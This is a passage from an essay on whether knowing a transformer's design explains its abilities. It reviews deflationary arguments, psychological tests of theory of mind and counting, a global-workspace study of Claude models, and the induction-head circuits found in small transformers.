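People who see the gap as empirical, as a matter of size or as a dispute about standards all agree that a trained transformer leaves something important to explain. Others doubt this. They argue that engineers build a transformer to predict text and know exactly how it works, so it is a mistake to look inside it for hidden understanding. If they are right, there is much less to explain than most researchers suppose.

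People who hold this view correctly describe a language model as a machine that predicts the next token. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still sums one up that way in a single sentence. The dispute is over whether this description shows what a model can do.

### Three versions of the view

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) give the bluntest version of this view in *Why machines do not understand*, a reply to Søgaard, who attributes opacity to size but had argued elsewhere that machines can understand language. In their account, a language model applies "a gigantically long equation" to its input, and the equation has nothing to do with meaning. People choose words to express what they intend, they argue, but only a human reader can recover that intention from the written text. Because training fits the equation to the words alone, the model learns only patterns among symbols.

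*Making AI Meaningful Again* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) had already applied similar reasoning to the first transformer, which Google researchers trained to translate. Landgrebe and Smith call such networks "agnostic" because engineers give them no prior knowledge of the task, but babies know much about solid objects before they learn any grammar. They illustrate the problem with the sentence "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow". If we change "slow" to "quick", "it" refers to the cat instead of the mouse, and a reader has to know something about hunting to see this.

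Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue from the training material instead. They claim that a system trained only on form (the text itself) has "a priori no way to learn meaning", so that we can know this before examining any trained model. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry about dictionaries in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

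Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, makes a more careful argument in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). When we type "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a model continues with "Neil Armstrong", he says, we have really asked it which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. We also know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", even though those words don't state a fact.

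Shanahan says that a system that only cut and pasted its training text could not solve unfamiliar reasoning problems, and that training may produce a fairly general ability to complete patterns. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote, calls current models "surely more than" stochastic parrots, Bender and colleagues' term for systems that stitch words together without regard to meaning.

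Shanahan objects to the careless use of words like "knows" and "believes". Some readers took him to mean that a model is *just* a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. Shanahan (2024) replies in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he was writing about how to use words, and that "belief" applies first of all to creatures that find things out and change what they do. A simple chatbot can't go and see whether a pot is full of water, as a person can. He thinks the word fits better as developers add vision, web searches and robot bodies. This version of the view leaves almost entirely open what procedure a model has learned, so it does little to close the gap between knowing a model's design and explaining what it does.

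### Training can supply what the design leaves out

Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, sets out the argument about babies as four premises:

1. People have a large body of knowledge, about objects and processes for example, before they acquire language.
2. People need this knowledge to acquire language.
3. A transformer's algorithm does not contain this knowledge before training.
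4. Any agent needs this knowledge to interpret human language correctly.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that transformers lack what is needed to communicate with us. Bonard grants all four premises for the sake of argument and points out that the conclusion doesn't follow. The second premise is only about how people learn, and a transformer might learn differently and acquire the knowledge during training. To rule this out, Landgrebe and Smith would need a further premise, that training cannot put such knowledge into the weights. The architecture doesn't establish that premise, because it fixes the written program but not the learned procedure.

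Some of Landgrebe and Smith's own evidence suggests that the missing premise is false. In January 2019 Google Translate turned a German sentence about giving an order to someone called Mehl, which is also the German word for flour, into "We have ordered flour to run". They explain that the system had seen too few examples of surnames used in this military way, a shortage of data that more training could fix. They also expected trouble with pronouns like the one in the cat sentence unless engineers could build in knowledge of the world. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use a very similar sentence, about a student who chose a class "because it was easy", to illustrate what attention enables a transformer to work out, even though nobody programmed facts about students into it.

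Landgrebe and Smith also concede that engineers cannot tell why a network gives a particular output, so it is hard to see how Landgrebe and Smith can be sure that knowledge plays no part in producing it.

The argument from design works for some programs. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. If a user mentioned a mother, it might reply "Tell me more about your family". Many users felt that it understood them, but its code contains every rule it uses to choose a reply, so anyone who reads the code can see that it matches keywords to stock phrases. Bonard gives its length as 200 lines, the same as Karpathy's toy transformer, but Karpathy's code contains none of the rules the transformer uses to choose a letter.

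Bonard makes the same point about goals. Although Chalmers remarked in 2020 that GPT-3 did not seem to have goals beyond completing text, a network might acquire the intermediate goal of working out what a writer is trying to say, because this would help it complete the writer's text. Bonard claims only that we can't rule out such a goal from GPT-3's design, not that GPT-3 has one.

Landgrebe and Smith make a more ambitious argument in their book. They claim that mathematics cannot model a will or consciousness, so no machine will ever have either. If this were true, it would apply to every possible computer program, including those whose workings nobody knows, so the transformer's known design would be irrelevant.

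Bonard's objection does not answer Bender and Koller, because they do have a premise about what training can achieve. Whether that premise is true depends on what gives words their meaning, which philosophers dispute. On Saul Kripke's theory, people who know almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to those who first used it. A model's use of the name might go back to them too, through the human writing it was trained on. Critics reply that a speaker must also intend to use the name as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Other philosophers hold that much of a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. For example, "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though nobody has ever seen one.

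Modern chatbots also don't fit the description "trained only on form" very well. During post-training, people give feedback on whether answers are accurate, and developers train many models on images too. Millière and Buckner report the argument that such feedback can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. So even if Bender and Koller are right about a model that learns from text alone, their argument doesn't settle what a chatbot can learn.

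### What a simple objective can produce

Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, compares training to evolution. Natural selection favours only what helps organisms leave descendants, yet it has produced eyes, wings and brains that model the world. Nobody could have predicted these from the definition of fitness. Similarly, training favours whatever reduces errors in predicting text, and the best way to reduce them may be something much richer than matching strings of words.

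Chalmers gives the example of the New York subway. A language model could memorise common phrases about it, but people write about many different journeys, often in new sentences. If the weights encoded the order of stations on each line, the model could predict the next stop even on a journey that nobody had described. Chalmers expects that predicting a broad enough range of text well enough requires internal models of this kind.

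"Predicting the next token" also sounds like a more modest task than it is. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A perfect next-token predictor would therefore also give every essay or proof its correct probability. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a related result for imperfect models. For example, if a program can tell a model's stories from human ones because the model's characters tend to change their names halfway through, then the model's next-token loss can be reduced further. Training that keeps lowering the loss can therefore fix faults that span many tokens, even though the loss scores only one token at a time.

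The comparison with evolution also shows how little we can learn about a particular case from the objective. Natural selection shaped cave fish too, and many of them have lost their eyes, so biologists have to examine a fish to find out whether it can see. Chalmers likewise says that whether current language models have models of the world is an empirical question, and in 2023 he thought that the ones they had often seemed fragile.

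Models trained on the same objective can have different abilities. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so next-token prediction cannot explain why only the second can tell us how to whisk an egg. They also find it odd to stop at "just a next-token predictor", since by the same reasoning the model is just multiplying numbers.

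They also argue that post-training changes what a model is for, just as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds for children. Shanahan thinks fine-tuning changes less, and that the result is still a model of human text, slightly skewed towards what the raters like. But he also says that what the finished product is matters more than how it was produced, which is a good reason not to judge a model by its training objective.

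### A machine that looks up every answer

None of this shows that a model that writes well understands anything. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that could pass Turing's test without any intelligence. A huge team of programmers fills a table with a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. When a judge types something, the machine looks up the whole conversation so far and prints the stored reply, without working anything out. Block concluded that the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process behind it.

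The known design helps show that no language model is literally a Blockhead. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of only 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, a lookup table would need 10²⁰ entries, too many to fit in GPT-2 small's weights, which take up about half a gigabyte. Millière and Buckner add that language models demonstrably produce text not in their training data.

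A model could still rely on memory much more than its answers suggest. For example, it may have seen an exam question and its answer in training. In their earlier introduction to language models, Millière and Buckner therefore recommend treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis, which researchers should try to refute with evidence. A more sophisticated sceptic would say that models blend memorised examples and succeed only on problems close to those they have seen.

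This is the strongest part of the deflationary view, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who infers an ability from fluent answers. But a sceptic who denies the ability needs evidence too. We know how Blockhead produces its answers, because it looks them up in a table. We can't tell from a transformer's formulas whether a particular model looks up an answer, blends several examples or applies a general rule. Shanahan accepts this for logical reasoning. He says that to trust a model's arguments fully, we would have to reverse engineer it and find a mechanism that follows the logic of the problem.

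### The limits that the design does set

In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner divide the evidence about language models into facts about the untrained model, such as its architecture and objective, and facts about the trained one. They think the first kind can settle some questions, but that disputes about what a model can do often require the second. They also find no agreed way to settle these disputes, partly because researchers use words like "reasoning" differently. The case that language models reason is weak if reasoning requires appreciating why premises support a conclusion. But there is growing evidence that transformers can learn general procedures that operate on structured information, which is all that reasoning requires on a less demanding definition.

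The untrained model sets some firm limits. A forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a pass has only 12 rounds in which one result can build on another. Suppose a coin is under one of five cups and a text lists which cups swap places. How each swap affects the coin depends on the earlier swaps. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find the coin in one pass for lists of every length.

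The same transformer can do better if it writes down where the coin is after each swap. Every new token starts another forward pass, which can use the last position written, so a list of 100 swaps gets at least 100 passes. The limit on a single pass therefore doesn't apply to the whole chatbot. Developers now train many models to write out intermediate steps like these, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

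We also can't infer the learned procedure just from the steps a model writes. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little relation to whether the final answer was correct. Some models even did better after training on steps that made no sense.

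## What psychological tests and the training objective explain

People, like language models, often explain their own thinking wrongly, so psychologists test them instead of relying on what they say. Many researchers now do the same with language models. Others start from the training objective and work out which mistakes it should cause. Both methods study the model from the outside, and they might not explain anything. In a play by Molière, a student doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep. Saying that a model answers questions about beliefs because it has a theory of mind might be no better.

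### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

Psychologists test theory of mind with false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something that the reader knows is false. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) tested 11 models on 40 such tasks, all newly written so that the models could not have memorized the answers. In half of the tasks, a container has a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what Sam would see if she opened the bag ("popcorn") and another about what she tells a friend she has found ("chocolate"). In the other half, someone moves an object while its owner is out, and the model has to complete a sentence about where the owner will look for it.

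A model could answer the false-belief stories correctly by assuming that the character is always wrong. Each task therefore includes three control stories in which the character knows the truth, for example because Sam opens the bag. It also includes a reversed version of every story, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label. A model has to get all 16 answers in a task right. If it picked one of the two words at random each time, it would succeed about once in 65,536 tries.

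Older models solved no tasks. Two models of the GPT-3.5 generation each solved 20 per cent, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which is about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. (*Making sense of transformer success* puts GPT-4 at the level of seven-year-olds, which doesn't match the published article.) The comparison with children is rough, because Kosinski scored the models more strictly than psychologists usually score people. Without the controls, davinci-003, one of the GPT-3.5 models, had solved 60 per cent of the tasks rather than 20.

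In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) had already challenged an early version of this work that lacked these controls. He changed the popcorn story so that Sam had no good reason to expect chocolate, and asked GPT-3.5 to complete "She believes that the bag is full of".

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
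| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her to ignore the label | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The model was also sensitive to details unrelated to beliefs. When the bag was transparent and the last sentence was "She loves eating", "popcorn" was the more likely completion, but an accidental extra space earlier in the prompt made "chocolate" more likely.

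Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the easy ones, and we shouldn't say that it is 99 per cent of the way to knowing how to multiply. Kosinski replies that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't show how often a model succeeds. Both points are reasonable. We need an average to estimate how reliable a model is, but a well-chosen failure can show that the model isn't using a particular procedure. Kosinski's controls support Ullman about davinci-003, whose score collapsed, but much less about GPT-4.

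Newer models are less easily misled by changes to the tests. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on each of Ullman's changes, since the originals might have been in the training data. They tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and found them consistently more robust to changes in the story or the wording. De Haan and colleagues think it more plausible that these models have become better at finding solutions that were already available to them than that they have acquired a new kind of reasoning about minds. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a test by Trott and colleagues of 41 models with downloadable weights, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character could know. Researchers have also moved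 on to harder tests, and *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) uses some that require more than the ability to solve simple false-belief tasks.

### Boxes and birds

*Making sense of transformer success* also discusses tests of two other abilities, one of which is keeping track of things as a text goes on. In 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster described the contents of seven boxes to a model, followed by a series of changes, and asked what was in one of the boxes. A short version might be: "Box 1 contains the key. Box 3 contains the cup. Move the key into Box 3. Box 3 contains". The contents of many boxes never change, so a model can often get the right answer by repeating the opening description. Kim and Schuster therefore looked separately at boxes whose contents had changed. Among the models they compared, only GPT-3.5 models could track these changes without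 special training.

Those models had also been trained on a great deal of computer code, in which variables change their values much as boxes change their contents. Kim and Schuster suggested that the ability came from this code. Their hypothesis is about how training produced an ability, and so about training-opacity, but the models differed in other ways too. A firmer test would train two otherwise identical models, one with code and one without.

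The other ability is property induction, which means judging how far a property of some things extends to others, such as whether all birds have an enzyme that crows have. In 2024, Simon Han and colleagues published a study that put questions of this kind to people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5's judgements often differed from people's, while GPT-4's mostly showed the same patterns. The main exception was that GPT-4 did not share people's tendency to become less sure when given certain extra evidence. People tend to find it more convincing that all birds have the enzyme if they hear that crows and peacocks have it than if they hear that crows, peacocks and rabbits do, even though the rabbits are extra evidence that the enzyme is widespread.

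GPT-4's answers were arguably the more sensible ones, so it would be strange to count that as a failure to reason. But it does suggest that the model was not reaching its judgements in quite the way people do. Both studies tested models from 2022 and 2023, and we should not read their results as limits on current models. A reasoning model can keep a written record of the boxes, as with the coin under the cups.

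### Right and wrong for the wrong reasons

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement about whether models have theory of mind to two meanings of "having" it. Some researchers mean that a model gives the answers people give, while others mean that it also computes them the way people do. Most positive findings concern the answers, and most negative ones are attempts to show that the computation differs, so both could be correct.

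This distinction also answers Kosinski, who suggested that either models that pass theory-of-mind tests have a theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people. Hu and colleagues draw an analogy with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises itself by touching the dot. A robot built to raise its arm whenever it sees a red dot would pass without recognising anything, but the test might still be a good one for chimpanzees, because nobody programmed them to pass it.

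Language models can also pass these tests for uninteresting reasons. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. A company may also train a model on examples it used to fail. One good answer therefore should not settle whether a model has a theory of mind. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one by one, as people who study animals do.

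Knowledge of published psychology research can skew a model's answers on psychological tests. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models to predict how people would answer a false-belief question about a violin and four coloured containers. Between 59 and 71 per cent of people chose the container where the owner had left the violin. GPT-5 predicted 80 to 85 per cent, and it cited published findings in 46 to 62 per cent of its written reasoning, such as the finding that 80 to 90 per cent of people choose the original container. Those findings usually come from simpler tests with two containers.

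Models can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A child who understands false beliefs may still fail a test because the story is too long to remember, and young children do better on versions that demand less of them. Ullman's transparent bag adds such a demand, because the reader has to work out that Sam can see the popcorn. People also do worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models did. Pi and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models kept their performance on altered stories that spelled out this kind of inference, for example by stating that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is inside. They think the errors may come from a lack of common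 sense about bags rather than an inability to represent beliefs.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) found both kinds of misleading result when comparing GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false-belief tests but struggled to recognise a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it. LLaMA2 beat people on that one test. Follow-up experiments suggested that GPT-4 could infer that the speaker didn't know but was too cautious to commit to that answer. LLaMA2 seemed to assume by default that speakers were ignorant, which was correct in these stories.

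The distinction between competence and performance is useful, but a model's defenders can abuse it. If they blame every failure on performance, no result could count against competence. They should therefore name the obstacle in advance and show that the model succeeds without it, as Pi and colleagues did. Researchers can also look inside a language model for information missing from its answers. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on the activity in a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. The classifier distinguished true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. A model may therefore contain information about what is true and still produce something false, though the classifier doesn't show that the model uses that information.

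Keller and Eisenmann also object to treating such abilities as all or nothing. People differ in how well they follow what others think, and we don't say that someone who misses a faux pas has no theory of mind. I think they are right about averages and degrees, but this doesn't refute Ullman's main point, because a gradual improvement in scores could still come from a procedure unlike ours.

### Why 29 is harder to count than 30

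McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, drew a different sort of prediction from the training objective. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. In counting, for example, the correct answer for a list of 29 letters is 29, however rarely people write that number.

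Bayes' rule shows how likelihood could matter anyway. If $x$ is the list and $a$ is a possible answer, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid a)\,P(a)}{\sum_b P(x \mid b)\,P(b)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $b$. $P(a)$ is how common the answer is in general, and $P(x \mid a)$ is how well the list fits it. For a perfect counter, the list fits only one answer, so every other term is zero and $P(a)$ makes no difference. But suppose a model registers the length of the list only roughly, so that the evidence favours 29 over 30 by three to one, while 30 is nine times as common in text. The odds are then nine to three in favour of 30, and the model gives the wrong answer three times out of four. If the evidence favoured 29 by a thousand to one, the model would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

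The experiments came out as predicted. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters with 97 per cent accuracy and lists of 29 with 17 per cent. It decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51 per cent accuracy when the message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. The high scores are also revealing, because a model that tends to answer "30" whenever a list is about that long will do well on lists of exactly 30 even if it counts poorly.

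Reasoning models should show a weaker effect, because numbering the letters one by one gives much better evidence about the total. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better overall, but it was still more accurate when the answer was likely, and it needed fewer intermediate steps in those cases. That result is two years old, and a current model that counts the letters by writing code should not favour 30. The size of the effect today therefore probably depends heavily on whether the model can use such tools.

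### What each kind of evidence predicts

Someone who concluded from ordinary tests that GPT-4 could count would have expected it to do about equally well on 29 and 30. Researchers used the training objective to predict a large difference, and they got its direction right. This is a good reason to think that the objective explains something, since it helped them find a failure that nobody would have expected in a person.

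The training objective predicts much less about what models can do. The Bayesian argument doesn't imply that a text predictor will learn to decode ciphers, and McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that models can do so at all. Psychological tests are better at discovering such abilities. They also support predictions, because a model that really tracks beliefs should cope with a new story about a bag, whatever the label says. This prediction failed for GPT-3.5 but has held up better for later models. So attributing an ability to a model does more than restate its test score, provided the attribution covers untested cases.

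The two approaches can explain the same mistake differently. Stories about misleading labels usually end with someone being fooled, so a text predictor may continue Ullman's altered stories in the familiar way. Pi and colleagues attribute the mistake to missing common sense. They got better answers by spelling out the inference, but that doesn't decide between the two explanations, because a statement that Sam recognises the popcorn also gives a text predictor stronger evidence against the familiar ending. To separate them, researchers could vary only how familiar the story is and keep the physical facts equally clear.

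Similar mistakes in people and models are also hard to interpret. The probability that it will rain and the probability that it won't should add to one, but when GPT-4 estimates such pairs, the sums deviate from one systematically, much as people's do. The model may share some process with people, or it may have learned to reproduce the judgements in human writing. Ku and colleagues add that models choose between gambles almost perfectly rationally when they write out their reasoning, but much more erratically when they don't, so the same model can look competent or incompetent depending on how it is tested.

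Neither approach meets Cummins's later demand that an analysis tie each simpler ability to a component that performs it. A false-belief score doesn't identify any part of the network, and the Bayesian argument explains why training would favour a certain bias but not where in the model that bias arises. Researchers have begun to identify the components involved. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* finds that models separate what is true from what a character believes by how they route information through a shared internal slot, and that they reuse this slot for beliefs about other people's beliefs. Such work could make "theory of mind" a claim about how a model produces some correct answers, rather than only a label for them.

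### A theory of the human mind as a hypothesis about a model

Psychology can also suggest what to look for inside a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) tested global workspace theory, an idea from the study of consciousness, on Anthropic's Claude models. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised systems that mostly work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of these systems can read it. We can talk about this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts an image that pops into your head with the circuits that adjust your posture, which you never notice.

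Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for information that a model is ready to put into words. They took the residual stream at a given layer and measured how a tiny change to it would alter the final layer, at that position and all later ones. Averaging over a thousand texts gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

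Multiplying a vector in the stream by this matrix and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens and the part of the model's activity that it picks out the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer.

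Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the team replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Swaps like this worked in 70 per cent of 50 similar questions on Sonnet 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

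The theory also predicts that routine processing should not need the workspace. In one experiment, the model was given a Spanish passage while the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An experiment on counting had a similar result. To break lines at a regular width, a model has to track their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space while it did so. When the team asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and replacing those in the forties with the corresponding ones in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

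It is unsurprising that changing the directions the lens finds affects what the model reports, because the lens finds them by their effect on the model's words. But nothing in the method guarantees that they also carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning, so that result is a real discovery. The prediction about routine processing is harder to assess. Gurnee and colleagues admit that it isn't always obvious which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that not needing it could serve as a definition of "automatic" for a language model, which would make the prediction impossible to disprove. The Spanish example is persuasive because most people would have called fluent continuation automatic before seeing the result.

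The swaps also often failed. In a broader test, the team replaced one country, month, animal or number with another and asked several questions about it. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap. Swaps of numbers failed most often, either because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the lens, which can only identify single tokens, represents them badly.

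Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the human brain, welcomed the study as a landmark. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) also lists important differences between Claude and the brain. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, which Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. Their first draft objected that nobody had shown this in Claude, but further analysis then found something similar. When the team fed the model a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through, the model settled sharply on one country. Dehaene and Naccache still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated. They point out that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, while a forward pass goes through each layer once.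 They also note that the J-space is spread over ordinary units rather than dedicated ones.

None of this settles whether Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. But the study explains more about what the model does than a test score would, because it ties one fairly simple ability, holding an intermediate result ready for later use, to something researchers can find and change inside the model. It doesn't explain how the model gets from spinning webs to "spider", or from "spider" to 8. To learn that, researchers have to trace which parts of the network write the intermediate result and which parts read it.

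## Whether circuits found inside models explain their performance

Researchers have explained, from the weights to the output, how very small transformers continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The circuit responsible is the induction head. This explanation is a good standard for judging newer work on commercial models, where researchers can explain much less of the computation.

### The two matrices of an attention head

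Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with one or two layers and no feed-forward blocks. They rewrote the attention formulas to make them easier to interpret. A head has four matrices of weights, but these only ever act in pairs. The match between the current position $t$ and an earlier position $s$ is

$$q_t \cdot k_s = \hat{x}_t^\top \,(W_q^\top W_k)\, \hat{x}_s,$$

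and what the head adds to the stream at $t$ because of position $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t,s}\,(W_o W_v)\, \hat{x}_s.$$

The first product, the query-key matrix, determines which positions the head draws on. The second, the output-value matrix, determines what the head copies from them. Researchers can therefore study these two functions separately.

In a one-layer model, researchers can turn each matrix into a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. One table shows how strongly each current token draws on each earlier token, and the other shows how much the earlier token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but many of the largest are easy to read. For example, a head may draw on an earlier "keep" when the current word is "in" or "at", and "keep" may raise the scores of "mind" and "bay".

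That head helps the model write "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But neither table covers all three words at once, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in their models. Someone who knew only that the model predicts text would have no reason to expect them.

They also asked whether they fully understood these one-layer models, and concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained but that the tables were far too big for anyone to hold in mind. This is a rare case in which size is the only remaining obstacle to understanding a model.

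### How two heads continue a pattern

A one-layer model can copy an earlier word, but it has to rely on general statistics about which words follow which. A two-layer model can use information about how the current word was used earlier in the same text. It does this with a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and copies it forward, and a second-layer head called the induction head.

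Let $e_s$ be the vector for the token at position $s$, and let $W^{\text{prev}}$ be the first head's output-value matrix. Leaving out the rescaling and the other heads, the stream at $s$ after the first layer is $e_s + W^{\text{prev}} e_{s-1}$. It now contains information about two tokens. When the second head computes its keys from this stream, the match between positions $t$ and $s$ includes the term

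$$e_t^\top \,(W_q^\top W_k)\, W^{\text{prev}}\, e_{s-1}.$$

Training makes this term large when the current token is the same as the token just before position $s$. The head then attends to position $s$, which holds the token that came next the last time the current token appeared.

Suppose the text is "Aunt Sally sad Aunt" and the model has to predict what follows the second "Aunt". Suppose also that a match scores 4 (after the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$) and anything else scores 0.

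| Position | Token | Token copied from the position before | Match with "Aunt" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | Sally | Aunt | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | sad | Sally | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | Aunt | sad | 0 | 0.017 |

The exponential of 4 is 54.6 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the second position gets 54.6 / 57.6, or about 95%, of the attention. The induction head copies the tokens in these proportions, so it strongly favours "Sally". If we switch off the first head, every match scores 0 and every position gets a quarter of the attention. "Aunt" occupies two of the four positions, so it makes up half of what the induction head copies, and the model no longer completes the pattern.

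The same steps work for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training. To test this, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a random string of tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the text. The team also checked the weights directly. A matrix that copies tends to make groups of tokens raise their own scores, an effect detectable from its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain vectors). The induction heads stood out from the model's other heads because their weights had the expected pattern for both matching and copying.

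This explanation identifies the parts, what each one does and how together they produce the behaviour, which is what philosophers ask of a mechanistic explanation. It also explains why induction heads of this type need two layers. But a model that continues patterns may not do so in this way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 also has a second method, in which the first head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies its *position*, and the second head moves one place on from it.

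### A sudden improvement during training

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads, besides repeating names, might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference shows how much the model gains from the extra context.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed snapshots of 34 transformers taken during training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before this, the probability a model typically gave the correct token was less than 16 per cent higher at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 50 per cent higher, and it stayed near that level for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period.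 One-layer models showed neither the abrupt improvement nor induction heads.

The models' mistakes changed as well. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it mentions "Mrs Potter". After the jump, a model was better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" but worse at predicting that first "Potter". It predicted another "Dursley" there, which is exactly the mistake an induction head would cause.

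Two things can happen together without one causing the other, so the team also changed the architecture. They added a trainable number $\alpha$ to each head, which mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", a head can match the current token against the previous one without help from another layer. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now have it too, and deeper models should have it sooner. Both predictions were correct.

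The team then removed attention heads from small trained models. In models without feed-forward blocks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In models with feed-forward blocks, the same experiment gave only suggestive evidence, because attention heads and feed-forward blocks may produce in-context learning together.

The evidence was weaker still for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no such removals for their full-scale models and only 15 snapshots of each during training. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning in these models as medium and correlational. The jump may, for example, be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers. The model would then acquire other mechanisms at the same time as induction heads, and those mechanisms might matter more in a large model.

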